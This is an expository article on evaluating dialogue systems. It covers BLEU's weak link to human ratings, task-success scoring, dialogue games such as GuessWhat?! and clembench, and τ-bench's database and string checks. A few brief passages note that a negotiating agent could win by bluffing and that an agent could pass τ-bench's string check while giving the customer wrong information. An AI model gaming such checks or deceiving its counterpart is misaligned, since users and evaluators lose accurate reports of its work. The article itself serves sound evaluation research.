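# Judging dialogue systems by task success instead of human ratings

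## Dialogue systems and the ways they are scored

A dialogue system is a program that converses with a person, or with another program, over several turns. Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, which many people consider the first, in 1966. It used a small set of rules and keywords and often answered users by rephrasing their own sentences. Newer systems mostly run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text in very large collections of writing. They change airline bookings, tutor pupils in mathematics and handle returns for online shops.

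There are two broad ways to evaluate a dialogue system. One is human judgement, in which people talk to the system or read its output, then give ratings or preferences. The other is to give the system a goal that takes conversation to reach. A conversation that ends in the goal state fixed beforehand is a task success, and the share of conversations that do so is the success rate. Counting successes is cheaper and easier to repeat than collecting human judgements, at least when a program can check the goal, but it is harder to tell how well the success rate measures the quality of conversation.

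### Conversation with a goal and conversation without one

Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, separate task-oriented systems from conversational agents. A task-oriented system helps a user complete a specific task, ideally in as few exchanges as possible. If someone wants an Italian restaurant near the museum, the system has to establish the cuisine, the area and perhaps the price range, look up a match and supply the phone number. A conversational agent is built for social talk on any subject, and its makers are usually pleased when a conversation runs to twenty turns, which would be a bad sign in the restaurant search.

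Task-oriented and open-ended chat systems overlap in practice. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues note in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, a review of 122 studies, that the literature uses "chatbot" and "dialogue system" interchangeably, and a single assistant may now rebook a flight and then discuss the in-flight film. But the difference matters a great deal for scoring. A program can check whether a restaurant search gave the user the right phone number. Open-ended chat has no such outcome to check, so for several years researchers who built chat systems measured how closely the systems' replies resembled human ones.

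### Comparing a reply with a stored one

The method looks sensible. Take a recorded conversation between people, cut it off just before a reply, let the system write the reply, and compare the result with what the person actually said. The comparison itself came from machine translation, where the standard score is BLEU. It counts how many of the words, word pairs and longer sequences in the new text also occur in the stored one:

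BLEU-N = b × exp(β₁ log P₁ + … + β_N log P_N)

P₁ is the share of single words that match, P₂ the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on up to length N. The β are weights, usually equal, and b is a penalty for replies that are too short. The formula in effect multiplies the shares, so a single share of zero makes the whole score zero. Most software adds a small smoothing constant to prevent this.

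BLEU scores a text by its word overlap with a reference. This works well enough for translation, where a sentence has a limited number of good versions, but a remark in conversation has many good replies. For example, one friend might suggest seeing a film, and in the recorded conversation the other declines and asks to do something more active. A system that instead agrees and mentions a new film about Alan Turing has also replied well, but if its reply shares no words with the recorded one, its BLEU score is 0.

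That example comes from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), which also tested how well automatic scores match human ratings. The researchers took 20 conversation openings from each of two collections, casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each opening they gathered five replies: a random line from elsewhere in the collection, three replies from different systems, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated every reply from 1 (not sensible here) to 5 (very reasonable). The researchers dropped two volunteers whose ratings barely agreed with the rest. They then computed the Spearman correlation between each automatic score and the ratings, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

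| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (also matches synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared word sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors (compares meanings) | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations between automatic scores and human ratings differs reliably from zero. The Twitter correlations are weak, and even they overstate how well the automatic scores work. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth, so its correlation of 0.34 mostly reflects shorter matches, which the smoothing constant lets count. Removing punctuation and common function words, which hardly affect meaning, lowered BLEU-2's correlation from 0.36 to 0.20.

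In the same study, the word-vector scores correlated only weakly with human ratings on Twitter and not at all on Ubuntu, yet they clearly separated the systems. The more elaborate retrieval system scored higher than the simple ones on both collections, with narrow error margins. A researcher who had only these scores would have reported the elaborate system as an improvement, and leaderboards based on such scores could mislead readers in the same way.

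The study was small, with one stored reply per opening and raters from a single department. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in narrow domains, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing, and thought that using several stored replies might help. Their paper was still the turning point in the argument, because it showed that a score may mean nothing if nobody has checked it against human judgments on the task at hand. Practice changed more slowly. BLEU was still in use among the studies that Braggaar and colleagues reviewed, which run to 2021, and researchers had used it to measure more than five different qualities.

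Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, showed people a conversation and five possible next lines, the real one and four random lines from the same collection, and asked them to choose the most fitting. Guessing gets 20%. Paid online workers chose the real line 66% of the time for film dialogue, 74% for Twitter and 53% for Ubuntu. Some of the errors came from ignorance or haste, since eight computer science students who knew Ubuntu reached 84% on that collection and spent about 50% longer on the survey. But the students reached only 70% on film dialogue. Random lines often fit the conversation, and a line that a system writes can also fit while looking nothing like the original.

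Researchers have since prompted language models to do the rating, listing the qualities to score. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict students' ratings of chatbots on ten qualities. The best entry was the organisers' baseline, a plain Llama-3-8B model, with an average correlation of 0.17, though the rules excluded any model of 13 billion parameters or more. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports 0.34 and 0.35 for a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on two qualities (intentionality and style) in 50 samples. Overall satisfaction seems to be easier to predict. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 customer-service conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with the panel was 0.85. These figures come from different conversations and raters, so they are not directly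 comparable, but they suggest that a strong model can now predict fairly well whether people will like a conversation, and much less well how they will rate its particular qualities.

These methods all try to predict a person's opinion. When a conversation has a goal, evaluators can instead ignore the wording and check the outcome. The variety of good replies is then no longer a problem, because any wording that gets the right parcel returned counts as a success. A smaller version of the problem remains when a task has several acceptable outcomes and the check allows only one. The goals can come from real errands or from dialogue games, which are constructed activities in which players reach a set goal mainly by talking.

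### Who converses and who scores

Anyone evaluating a dialogue system must choose who or what talks to it and who or what judges the conversation. The usual terms conflate these choices. "Human evaluation" may mean that people talked to the system or that they read transcripts of someone else's conversation, and the survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) reports work in which ratings from the two groups differ markedly. In *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) divide evaluation into automatic, human-involved and simulator-based methods. But "automatic" describes the scorer and "simulator-based" describes the conversation partner, so an evaluation can be both or only one.

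The partner may be a person or a program. If it is a program, it is either a simulated user, now usually a language model instructed to play a customer or a pupil, or a copy of the system under test, which is called self-play. The scorer may be a person, a program that judges quality, or a check of the outcome. The best-known example of an outcome check is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The customer has written instructions, such as to return one item and change the address on another order. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to alter the company's database. It succeeds if the database ends up identical to the single correct version and its replies contain the information the customer needed. A program checks the replies by searching for the expected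 strings.

The table gives one example for each combination.

| | A person scores | A program judges quality | A check of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The partner is a person** | In the competition of Mendonça and colleagues, students chat with a bot for about 15 turns and then rate it | A Llama-3-8B model scores those same student chats on ten qualities | Seshadri and colleagues have people in the United States talk to a shop's agent; the database comparison gives a success rate of 45.2% |
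| **The partner is a program** | Three people rate transcripts of an agent serving a simulated customer, in the study by Bodhwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 grades transcripts from the same study for quality of service | The database check of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, marks each of those conversations as success or failure |

Two of these studies separate the effect of the scorer from the effect of the conversation partner. Bodhwani and colleagues kept the conversations fixed and varied the scorer, and found that the panel's satisfaction gave almost no indication of whether the task had succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the scorer fixed and varied the partner. They ran all 165 tasks of τ-bench with the same agent and the same database check, but replaced the simulated customer with 451 people.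 The agent did worse with people than with most of the simulated customers. Classifying evaluations only as "human" or "automatic" would hide both results, because it doesn't distinguish who scores a conversation from who takes part in it.

Scoring a dialogue system by task success removes the need for human raters, but people still have to talk to the system unless researchers simulate the users. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, nobody had to rate anything, but each participant was still expected to spend 35 to 40 minutes on four conversations. With about 40 participants in most groups, that comes to roughly 25 hours of conversation per group. Bodhwani and colleagues put the cost of a conversation with a simulated user and a language-model judge at a few cents. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also cites cost as a reason for simulation, along with the time that studies with people take and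 the difficulty of reproducing them. A paper that advertises an automatic evaluation may have automated only the judging or only the user's side of the conversation.

The columns overlap somewhat. When no database records a task's outcome, a language model may read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools over several turns, found that such a judge agreed with people more about success than about dialogue quality. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.68 for success and 0.53 for five aspects of quality. The judge's quality scores also ranked the agents quite differently from their completion rates, with a correlation of only 0.23.

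Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers use simulated users both to produce the customer's side of a conversation and to fill in the customer's survey afterwards. A simulated user may poorly imitate how people talk, what they think of a conversation, or both.

### Common ground, reliability and validity

Two friends, Ana and Ben, arrange by phone to meet at noon at the station. Both have the main entrance in mind, but neither knows that the other does. If Ben asks whether she means the entrance with the clock, and Ana says yes, the entrance becomes part of their common ground, which is what both know and know that they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. They compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players must agree on the piece and also keep time with each other.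 Grounding is the process of establishing common ground, and Ben's question is part of that process.

Suppose a researcher measures how well friends make arrangements by phone by counting how many pairs actually meet. The measure is reliable if the same pairs in the same circumstances produce about the same count next week. It is valid if it measures the ability it is said to measure. A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid. At a station with a single entrance, every pair meets every week, including those who misunderstood each other on the phone, so the count is consistent but doesn't measure how well they made arrangements. At a station with two entrances, pairs who agreed on nothing would still meet half the time if each friend chose an entrance at random. This is the chance level, the success rate of pairs who guess without using the conversation.

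Braggaar and colleagues describe a common trade-off. Human ratings are more valid because they come closer to what people experience, but less reliable because they are subjective. Automatic scores are more reliable but less valid. The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues illustrates both sides. BLEU gives the same reply the same score every time, but its scores on the Ubuntu conversations had no detectable relation to quality. Individual human raters agreed only moderately, with a median kappa of about 0.55, yet the averages of two random halves of the group correlated at about 0.95. Averaging over a dozen people makes human ratings more reliable, but it requires paying all of them.

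Deriu and colleagues want an evaluation method to be automatic, repeatable and correlated with human judgement. Correlation with human ratings is a reasonable test of validity for a score like BLEU, which is meant to stand in for a rater. A success rate serves a different purpose, so it may differ from human ratings without being wrong. Its validity depends on the task, particularly on whether a system could reach the goal without the skills the test is supposed to measure.

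## Why collaborative games can be scored by machine

A program can check a parcel return because the shop keeps a database of its parcels. Most conversations leave no such record, but researchers can create one by inventing a small task that players can finish only by talking, and by deciding in advance what counts as finishing it.

Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, defines a dialogue game as a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a predetermined goal state "primarily by means of producing and understanding linguistic ...". The last condition excludes chess, which two people can play in silence, but Schlangen notes that booking a train ticket would qualify. A purpose-built game mainly adds control, because the designer knows everything the players need to find out and decides what each of them knows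 at the start.

Schlangen also borrows an idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who held that a game combines a goal that can be described without reference to the game with rules that make the goal harder to reach than it needs to be. In football the goal is to get the ball into the net, and the rules forbid carrying it there. In the word game Taboo, one player tries to get another to say a certain word without using that word or the words most closely related to it. Without this rule, the clue-giver could just say the word, and the game would not measure anything.

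Dialogue games differ in their goals. In a reference game, one player gets the other to pick out an object. In an information game, players ask for and give facts. In a construction game, they build something together, and in a navigation game, they find their way through a space. A negotiation game ends in an agreement, and a teaching game ends when one player has learnt something from the other. Most games mix these types. For instance, guessing an object by asking questions combines reference and information.

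### What the designer settles in advance

In the reference game from clembench, a collection of dialogue games for testing language models, players A and B receive the same three pictures, each drawn with characters on a five-by-five grid. Only A knows which picture is the target. A describes it, and the pair wins if B then picks the target.

The designer has fixed the goal state here, so the right answer is known before the game begins and nobody has to work it out from the conversation afterwards. A knows the target but B has to choose it, so neither can win alone except by luck. The odds of a lucky win are easy to calculate, since B will be right a third of the time if B ignores A. Each player may also see the pictures in a different order, which stops A from winning by saying "the first one".

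The final move must also be restricted. B has to name one of three pictures, so a program only has to compare B's label with the target's. If B could reply "the one that looks a bit like a T", the evaluator would again need a human judge, or a program that imitates one, to interpret the reply. Before the final move, the players can write anything. A can say that the picture looks like a T or list the filled cells row by row, and both descriptions count equally if B finds the target.

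In *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) call this kind of scoring reference-free because nobody has to write model answers. That makes new rounds easy to produce. Software can generate new grids, though for Taboo someone still has to put some work into choosing words and the related words to forbid. The designer can also ensure that each round has exactly one correct outcome, which is harder to guarantee for a real errand.

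A game that lacks one of these features can't be scored in the same way. In visual dialogue, which Schlangen describes as perhaps one of the simplest game types, one player sees a picture and its caption, while the other sees only the caption and asks ten questions about the picture. The players have different information, but the questions serve no further goal, so there is no task success to measure.

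### Shared goals and private ones

In the reference game the two players win or lose together, so A has no reason to describe the wrong picture and B has no reason to choose one that doesn't fit the description. The evaluator can therefore attribute a loss to a poor description, a poor reading of it or bad luck, and not to deception. But the score measures the pair, so a program that sees only the result can't tell which player was at fault.

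Players with a shared goal may still divide the work unevenly. Schlangen distinguishes a cooperative player, who does their best to understand and answer the other's requests, from a collaborative one, who treats the goal as their own and volunteers what might help. Schlangen's research group designed a game, MeetUp, to encourage collaboration. Two players move through separate copies of a virtual building, unable to see each other, and have to end up in the same room. Many pairs found it easier for one player to stop moving and just answer the other's questions. A program can check whether both players are in the same room, but that check gives the same score whether both players collaborate or one only answers questions.

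Negotiation games are different because each player also has a private interest. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide some items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. A program can add up the points as easily as it checks a target, but the points are harder to interpret. Suppose A values a book at 7 points and a hat at 3, while B values the book at 4 and the hat at 6. If A takes the book and B takes the hat, they score 13 points in total. If A bluffs B into giving up both, A's score rises from 7 to 10, but B gets nothing and the total falls to 10. A's higher score could reflect skill, dishonesty or a weak opponent.

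*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes Deal or No Deal as integrative, meaning that both sides can gain from a good agreement. It contrasts this with distributive negotiation, such as haggling over the price of a used bicycle, where every euro one side gains is a euro the other loses. Scores in distributive games are meaningless when a model plays a copy of itself, because the two copies' results always average out to half. EPFL dlab (2024), a research group at a Swiss university, therefore reports only how often a model completes such games, and in cooperative games it checks whether both copies can do better than half. Comparisons between models can also be unreliable. Pollo et al. (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated an earlier negotiation test and found its ranking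 of models ambiguous.

### GuessWhat?! and MutualFriends

In GuessWhat?!, two players see the same photograph, which contains between 3 and 20 objects. Software assigns one of the objects at random to one player, the oracle. The other player, the questioner, tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. The oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", which would fit a question about whether a man wears glasses when his face is hidden. In one game the questioner learnt that the object was not a person, that someone was wearing or holding it, that it was a snowboard, that it was not the red one, and finally that the person in blue was holding it.

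In *GuessWhat?!* (de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, 2016), the questioner sees a list of objects only when ready to guess, and must choose from that list. This restriction allows a program to compare the chosen object with the assigned one. The game's inventors proposed the success rate as an automatic measure because no existing automatic score agreed well with human ratings of dialogue.

De Vries and colleagues paid more than 10,000 online workers to play 155,280 games. The players won 84.6%, lost 8.4% and left 7.0% unfinished. They found the object 95% of the time when the picture had three objects and about 70% of the time when it had twenty. Strangers on the internet may not care about the shared goal the rules give them, so the researchers paid bonuses for making fewer mistakes, let players report each other, and banned those who collected too many reports. They also imposed a small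 penalty for each question to encourage informative ones.

Programs can take over every role. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017) used one program to write the questions, a second to answer them, and a third to pick an object from the list after the questions ended. Because no person had to play, they could run as many games as they liked and use the wins as a training signal for the question writer. This improved the success rate by about 10% over training on human games alone.

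In MutualFriends, a game that He, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2017, two players each have a private list of friends, with details such as school, subject and employer. Exactly one friend appears on both lists. The players chat freely to work out who it is, and they win when both select that friend. Suppose each list has eight names. The first player says that five of her friends work at the same bank. The second has no friends at that bank, which rules out those five. He then says that all of his friends studied physics or law. Only one of the first player's remaining three did, so she names him, and both select him. If they had picked at random without talking, the chance of both choosing the right friend would have been 1 in 64.

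In MutualFriends, the players have to decide for themselves who starts, which detail to mention first and when they have heard enough, whereas the rules of GuessWhat?! settle who asks and who answers. Schlangen expects strict roles to reduce this coordination, and with it the need to establish common ground, so the success rate in MutualFriends probably depends on more conversational skills than in GuessWhat?!.

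### How much has to pass through the talk

For a guessing game one can calculate the best success rate that any questioner could reach. Take a picture with 20 equally likely objects and a questioner who gets k truthful yes/no answers. Each answer is one of two possibilities, so there are at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers. The questioner makes one guess for each sequence, which means that at most 2ᵏ of the 20 objects can ever lead to a correct guess. The best possible success rate is therefore

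min(1, 2ᵏ/20)

To reach it, the questioner has to choose questions that split the remaining objects roughly in half. A questioner who names objects one at a time ("Is it the chair? Is it the lamp?") does much worse, with a success rate of (k + 1)/20 after k questions.

| Answers (k) | Best possible | Naming one object at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% |
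| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 30% |

A questioner who gets no answers has a 5% chance of picking the right object out of 20. Always picking the right one takes about 4.3 bits of information, and a yes/no answer carries at most one. A pair that wins 80% of games must have passed at least four answers' worth of information through the conversation, whatever the wording. If a pair wins more often than its number of answers allows, the questioner is getting information some other way. Perhaps some objects are targets more often than others, or the answers contain more than yes or no. If the pair wins less often, information was lost somewhere, but the success rate doesn't show where. The questions may have been wasteful, the answers wrong or the final guess careless.

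In the study by de Vries and colleagues, players asked more questions as pictures contained more objects. The number rose faster than it would if each question halved the remaining objects, but more slowly than if players named the objects one by one. Some people prefer to go through the objects in turn, and others ask an extra question to be sure. Players also can't see the list of objects, so they may overestimate how many there are.

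Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018), in *Answerer in Questioner's Mind*, built a questioner that deliberately tries to halve the set of possible objects. It keeps a probability for each object, predicts how the other player would answer each question in a human-written set, and asks the one with the highest expected information. A question that splits the objects evenly gives one bit, while asking about a single object out of 20 gives only about 0.29, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

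This questioner won 63.63% of its GuessWhat?! games after three questions and 78.72% after ten, compared with 84.4% for people and 16.04% for a baseline without it. Pictures in the game have about eight objects on average, and three perfect yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one object in eight, so the remaining failures came largely from mistakes in seeing and answering. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in a simpler game with 10,000 candidate pictures of digits, where the answers are counts. With perfect digit recognition, their questioner nearly always found the target within six questions. It found the target 51% of the time with 95% recognition and 39% of the time with 90%.

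### clembench

GuessWhat?! needed purpose-built programs, but a large language model can play a new game after reading the rules. *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability to turn dialogue games into a general test. A program called the Game Master gives each player the rules in a prompt, checks every reply, and passes on to the other player only what the rules allow. In the standard setting, one model plays all the roles.

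In the benchmark's version of Taboo, the guesser has three attempts, and the pair scores 100 divided by the number of attempts used, or 0 if all three fail. Suppose the word is "ugly", and the clue-giver may not use "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". The first clue describes something unpleasant to look at, and the guesser says "eyesore". The second explains that the word describes a quality, the guesser says "ugly", and the pair scores 50. The first version of the benchmark also included the reference game, Wordle (guessing a five-letter word from feedback on its letters) and a drawing game, in which one player tells the other how to copy a picture and a program compares the two grids cell by cell.

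One game tests common ground directly. A model plays a traveller who answers a travel agent's questions about a trip. Between questions, the Game Master, which is a program, privately asks the model whether the agent already knows certain facts, such as the departure city. The program tracks what the traveller has disclosed, so it can mark each answer. Because a player could often be right by guessing, the score uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

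Clembench treats a broken rule differently from a lost game. If a player's reply doesn't have the required form, the Game Master asks again, and after a certain number of failures it aborts the game. A model's Played score is the percentage of games it completes. Quality is its average score on those games, including lost games, which usually score 0. The overall clemscore is the average Played score times the average Quality, divided by 100. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, completed 28.57% of its games with a Quality of 41.70, which gives a clemscore of 11.91.

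Clemscore multiplies Quality by the share of games completed. This matters because Quality alone can mislead, as the separation of "two failure modes" in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) implies. In the 2023 results, Falcon-40B, an open model, completed only two games in the benchmark. It happened to do well in both, so its average Quality was 75, above GPT-4's 62. Its clemscore was 0.71, compared with 59.48 for GPT-4.

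However, a model's clemscore can fall when the model gets slightly better at following the rules. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026) explains that Quality is undefined for a game that a model never completes, so the average leaves that game out. Suppose a benchmark has two games, and a model always completes the first with a Quality of 80 and never completes the second. Its clemscore is 50 × 80 / 100 = 40. If it then completes one round in a hundred of the second game and loses it, its average Quality falls to 40 and its clemscore to about 20.

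Chalamalasetti and colleagues admit that the Game Master rejected even slight variations in form, so a low Played score may partly reflect how strict the program is. They preferred this to a more lenient check, which would have required interpreting what the players meant.

For *clembench2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) wrote new rounds for every game and retested 19 of the earlier models. The two rankings agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 (1 would be identical order), which suggests that the scores don't depend much on the particular words and pictures. The researchers also played four of the games themselves and averaged a Quality of 86.93, which they regard as expert performance because they knew the games well. By 2025 the best model on the leaderboard, o3-mini, had reached 82.23 on the same games.

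*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent published results, from nine models playing 14 games in 30 languages. In English, GPT-5.4 had a clemscore of 91.8 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4. The best open-weight model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 68.2, and the weakest model, the much smaller Apertus-1.5-8B, scored 21.4. Across all models and languages, average scores were highest for picture-description games (71.5) and lowest for word games (39.1). The set of games has changed since 2023, so the scores of 59.48 and 91.8 aren't directly comparable, but the rise is far too large to come only from the change of games.

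Hakimov and colleagues ran each language once and have no human or random-player scores for each language, so small differences between models mean little. They also found a few combinations of game and language in which models completed almost nothing, which they blame on the program that reads the replies. The 14 games include Wordle and a text-based map game, which have a single player. In those games the model exchanges messages only with the Game Master and has no partner who must understand it, so part of the clemscore measures reasoning and rule-following more than conversation.

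Clemscores partly match people's preferences. Beyer and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.65 across 30 models. Agreement with HELM, a collection of conventional tests, was lower, at 0.39 across 18 models. Hakimov and colleagues found a tau of 0.60 with the same site, since renamed LMArena, but for only five models. Nemotron-3-Ultra accounts for much of the disagreement. It came third of the nine models on the English games and 91st in the users' ranking.

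## What counts as success, and how it differs from satisfaction

A model can rank third on a set of dialogue games but 91st in a ranking by users, partly because winning a game is different from pleasing a user. People often call both "success", so task success needs an exact definition. Let G be the set of end states that the evaluator chose as the goal before the conversation began, and let s be the state in which the conversation ended. The score is 1 if s belongs to G and 0 otherwise.

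This definition ignores how the conversation reached its end, but it does require that a conversation took place. Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the usual success rate for systems that book hotels and restaurants doesn't come from real conversations with the system. Software takes the customer's lines from a recorded conversation between two people, has the system reply to each line, and checks whether the replies contain everything the customer asked for. The customer wrote those lines in answer to someone else, so if the system offers one hotel, the next recorded line may still be "the second one, please".

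Lubis and colleagues call this measure "insufficient at best, and misleading at worst". They instead keep the recorded conversation up to some point and take only the next reply from the system. A trained program then estimates how well the conversation would end from there. In a trial with people, these estimates correlated strongly with the systems' actual performance.

The evaluator also has to decide whose goals count. In 2003, Traum, Robinson and Stephan tested an army training simulation (*Evaluation of multi-party virtual reality dialogue interaction*). The trainee plays a lieutenant who gives orders to simulated soldiers. On the way to help another platoon, the lieutenant comes across a road accident and an injured boy. It may not be possible to both help the boy and reach the platoon, so no single end state counts as success. Trainees also ask for things that the software can't do.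 In one session the trainee started ten tasks, of which three were impossible for the software and five succeeded. The success rate is 50% if every task counts and 71% if only the possible ones do. Traum and colleagues call these rates "subjective" and "objective", although neither involves the trainee's opinion.

### Success, efficiency, belief and satisfaction

Efficiency depends on how many turns or words, or how much time or money, a system uses to reach the goal. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures it separately from accuracy for agents that use software tools. Every model gets the same tools and the same 191 long tasks. For each task, people drew a graph of the evidence an agent may legitimately need, so a program can credit each tool call that obtains some of this evidence or helps a later call obtain it. Two agents that finish the same number of tasks may differ greatly in how many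 of their calls were useful.

Users can also wrongly believe that a task is done. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with an AC adapter. The agent failed to find the one lamp that met the request, and the customer approved its recommendation without checking the features. A language model played the customer, but a real person might easily have done the same, and would have left satisfied and discovered the mistake when the parcel arrived.

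Satisfaction is how the user feels about the conversation, and researchers usually measure it with survey questions. The table compares the lamp conversation with two others. Its entries for belief and satisfaction are guesses about a typical customer.

| Conversation | Task success | Efficiency | Customer believes it is done | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the wrong lamp, with the customer's approval | No | Ordinary | Yes | High until the parcel arrives |
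| The agent correctly refuses to refund a non-refundable ticket | Yes | High | No | Low |
| The agent makes the right exchange after forty turns and many repeated questions | Yes | Low | Yes | Mixed |

Studies don't always distinguish between these measures. Braggaar and colleagues found that satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency are among the things dialogue researchers most often set out to measure. But different studies measured the same property in quite different ways, and some used one name for different properties. To compare two success rates, a reader therefore has to look up what each evaluator counted as success.

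### Four ways to score an outcome

The simplest score is right or wrong, as when a player picks the target picture or doesn't, so a near miss scores the same as a wildly wrong guess.

If the system can rank all the candidates, the evaluator can use the rank of the correct answer instead. Suppose a questioner orders 20 objects from most to least likely in each of three games, and the correct object comes first, second and tenth. The success rate is 1/3, because only one top choice was correct. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53. This score distinguishes a system that ranks the correct answer second from one that ranks it near the bottom, so it can detect smaller improvements. It is also easier to misread, because a random ordering of 20 objects scores about 0.18 on average, while a random choice is correct 5% of the time. The score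 also gives partial credit to an agent that ranks the correct parcel second, even though this doesn't help a user who wants that parcel returned.

Points work well for outcomes that come in degrees, such as the value of a deal or the size of a donation. An average can hide differences, since an agent that always gets 5 points out of 10 has the same average as one that gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Adding points from different tasks also requires a common scale.

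The evaluator can also compare the whole final state of a record, such as a shop's database, with the state it should be in. This suits tasks in which an agent could do several things and should leave everything else alone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for such a comparison. The answer key should include every state that a successful agent could produce. The comparison should also cover parts of the record unrelated to the task, so that it catches unwanted changes. Finally, the state should be complex enough that a random or trivial change won't match the key.

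| Score | What the program compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | The final choice and the target | Near misses |
| Rank | The target's place in an ordered list | Whether the system would have acted on the right answer |
| Points | The value of what the players obtained | How hard that value was to obtain |
| Final state | The whole record and its correct version | Anything the record doesn't hold, such as whether the customer agreed |

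All four need a task with an outcome that can be checked, and researchers often simplify the conversation to get one. *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration* (Mannekote, 2023) reviewed systems meant to work with a person on a shared goal and found that every one used a task chosen to make automatic scoring possible. For example, in games where one player gives instructions and the other carries them out, designers commonly forbid the second player to start a conversation, or allow only clarifying questions, though real assistants have to speak up when they notice a problem.

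### How τ-bench checks a conversation

τ-bench has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a document with the company's rules but can't see the customer's instructions. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle.

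The score is a product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The score is the product of two components, r_action and r_output. The r_action component compares databases, and the agent passes here if the only change is the return of the bottle, refunded to Mei Davis's credit card. The r_output component checks the agent's replies for the required facts, in this case the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the right return but never mentions 41.64 therefore gets 0. The agent is otherwise free to look up any information and word its replies as it likes.

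For this to work, each task must have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each customer's instructions, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, and rewrote any instructions that allowed different outcomes. If the instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different one each time. The researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one model may have introduced a bias.

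They also acknowledge that a score of 1 may not be enough for real success. An agent that returns the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm breaks the shop's rules, but leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asks. The check on the replies is even looser. The program only looks for the strings, so an agent could attach the two amounts to the wrong options and pass. The score also depends on the simulated customer, which Seshadri and colleagues found to be an unreliable stand-in for a person.

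In the original tests GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. That model is now old, but the manual inspection is still useful because it shows how the agent failed, while the success rate scores every failure as zero. In one run of the 115 retail tasks, the agent failed 40. Four of these failures came from typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Of the other 36, over half involved a wrong detail in a database change or missing or wrong information for the customer. In a quarter, the agent took the wrong kind of action, usually because it overlooked a rule, and in about a fifth it handled only part of the request.

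### Succeeding every time

A company cares whether an agent handles the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. An average success rate can't settle this, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It differs from pass@k, a common measure for code-writing, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

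pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

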